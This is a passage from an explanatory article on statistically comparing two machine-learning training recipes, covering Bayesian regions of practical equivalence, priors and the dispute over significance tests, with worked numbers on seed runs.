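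Squaring the differences gives a single failed run a lot of weight. If B's worst run had scored 93.0, both recipes would have the same mean and B would still lead at four of the five ranks, but ε would be 0.80 in A's favor. This weighting is more suitable for a team that fears failed runs than for one that can repeat them.

The ratio also doesn't measure the size of a gain. A lead of 0.003 points at every rank would give a ratio of 0, the same as B's lead of 0.3, although Ulmer and colleagues describe lower values as a sign of a larger gap in performance.

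When researchers rank many models, it is also hard to find one threshold that gives consistent results for every pair. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) avoids the threshold by calculating each model's ratio against all the others and ranking the models from lowest ratio to highest.

### The probability of a gain that matters

Bayesian analysis can give the probability that B is better. It starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible difference is before the experiment, and combines it with the scores to get a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each difference is afterwards. For N paired differences with average m and standard deviation s, Williams gives a posterior for the true difference Δ that amounts to

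Δ = m + (s/√N) × t

where t follows the t-distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. This uses a *flat prior*, which treats every difference as equally plausible in advance. For the team's five seed pairs, m is 0.30 and s/√N is 0.045, and the probability that B is better comes to 99.9%.

That figure counts even the tiniest lead. To find the probability of a useful gain, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, add a *region of practical equivalence*, a range around zero that serves the same purpose as an equivalence margin. They then apply a cutoff such as 95%:

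- If at least 95% of the posterior lies inside the region, the recipes are practically equivalent.
- If at least 95% lies beyond the region on one side, one recipe is practically better.
- Otherwise, the question stays open.

With a region of practical equivalence of ±0.2 points, 95.5% of the posterior for B's lead lies above the region, so B is practically better. Widening the region to ±0.25 points lowers that share to 84%, which is too little to decide whether B is practically better.

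Benavoli and colleagues compared five older classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, using cross-validation. Their region was ±1 point of accuracy. For each of the 540 comparisons, they also ran a t-test with the Nadeau–Bengio correction:

| Bayesian verdict | t-test not significant | t-test significant |
|---|---|---|
| Practically equivalent | 74 | 6 |
| Practically different | 0 | 142 |
| Undecided | 267 | 51 |

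The Bayesian method identified 74 of the 341 non-significant results as real evidence of equivalence, though 40 of those came from a single pair, two versions of the same decision-tree program. In six other comparisons, the difference was significant but too small to matter. One of these had a p-value of 0.048, although nearly all of the posterior lay within one point of zero.

A one-point region makes sense for accuracy, but other scores are harder to interpret. For these, Williams suggests a default of ±0.1s, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. For the team's seed pairs, that would be ±0.01 points, or one picture in 10,000.

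A region this narrow makes equivalence almost impossible to establish. Even if the average difference is exactly zero, a comparison needs about 390 paired differences for 95% of the posterior to fall inside the region. One of Williams's own examples uses 176 averaged differences to compare two trained models that detect whether a mouse is visible in a video. In that example, 66% of the posterior is inside the region, 32.6% is on the side of one model and 1.4% is on the side of the other, so the comparison is inconclusive. With 176 differences, no more than about 81% could have fallen inside, whatever the result.

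### The dispute over p-values

Benavoli and colleagues want machine-learning researchers to abandon significance tests, mainly because a p-value doesn't give the probability of a hypothesis, which is what researchers want. Like Jones and Tukey, they believe that exact equality never occurs, and they add that a cutoff of 0.05 has no practical meaning. Agarwal and colleagues also avoid significance tests, because people misread them and because they reduce results to a yes or a no.

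The main defense of significance tests is that they have a known error rate, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Knopov and Shvai draw this contrast between TOST and the Bayesian region, and they checked TOST's error rate on their 1,000 networks. They added the margin to one group's scores, so that the two groups were no longer equivalent, and counted how often TOST still certified them as equivalent. Over 28 settings, the highest rate was 5.5%, close to the intended 5%. This guarantee is valuable in a contest because the organizer and an entrant are unlikely to agree on a prior.

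The prior can make a large difference. Suppose the team has B's lead of 0.30 points from independent seeds and treats the standard error of 0.10 as exact. With a flat prior, the probability that B's true lead exceeds 0.2 points is 84%. But under a flat prior, a gain of 50 points is as plausible as one of 0.1. If the team's experience suggests that the effects of such changes are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the probability drops to 24%. A critic of p-values can argue that this experience is relevant and that a significance test leaves it out. This argument is good if the team can base its prior on records of earlier changes, but weaker if it has to guess.

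The margins are also a matter of judgment. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) accepts that a region of practical equivalence has no uniquely correct limits. Significance levels are no less arbitrary, but people can at least debate a margin in practical terms, such as how many extra errors a user would tolerate. Benavoli and colleagues show that the 95% cutoff for the verdicts can be justified in a similar way, since it suits someone who considers a wrong verdict 20 times as bad as no verdict.

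With a flat prior, the Bayesian and frequentist analyses give the same numbers. For the five seed pairs, the one-sided p-value for an improvement and the posterior probability that B is no better than A are both 0.0013. A team that keeps adding runs until the posterior probability looks convincing will therefore be misled as often as one that does the same with the p-value.

The same applies to testing many changes and keeping the best. Williams argues that the region of practical equivalence reduces this problem, but how much depends on the region's width. Suppose the team tests 20 useless changes, each against its own baseline runs, with a flat prior and a known standard error of 0.10 points. The chance that at least one change is judged practically better is about 8% with a region of ±0.1 points and about 56% with a region of ±0.01 points.

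Neither a posterior probability nor a p-value can correct a flawed comparison. In another of Williams's examples, the posterior probability that one mouse detector was practically better than another rounded to 100%, and the p-value was about 4 in 100 billion. But the score treated the losing model's outputs as probabilities, which they were not designed to be. After Williams rescaled both models' outputs, it was no longer clear which detector was better.

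If researchers publish the score of every run, as Agarwal and colleagues did, readers who disagree with the chosen margin, prior or significance level can redo the calculation with a different one.
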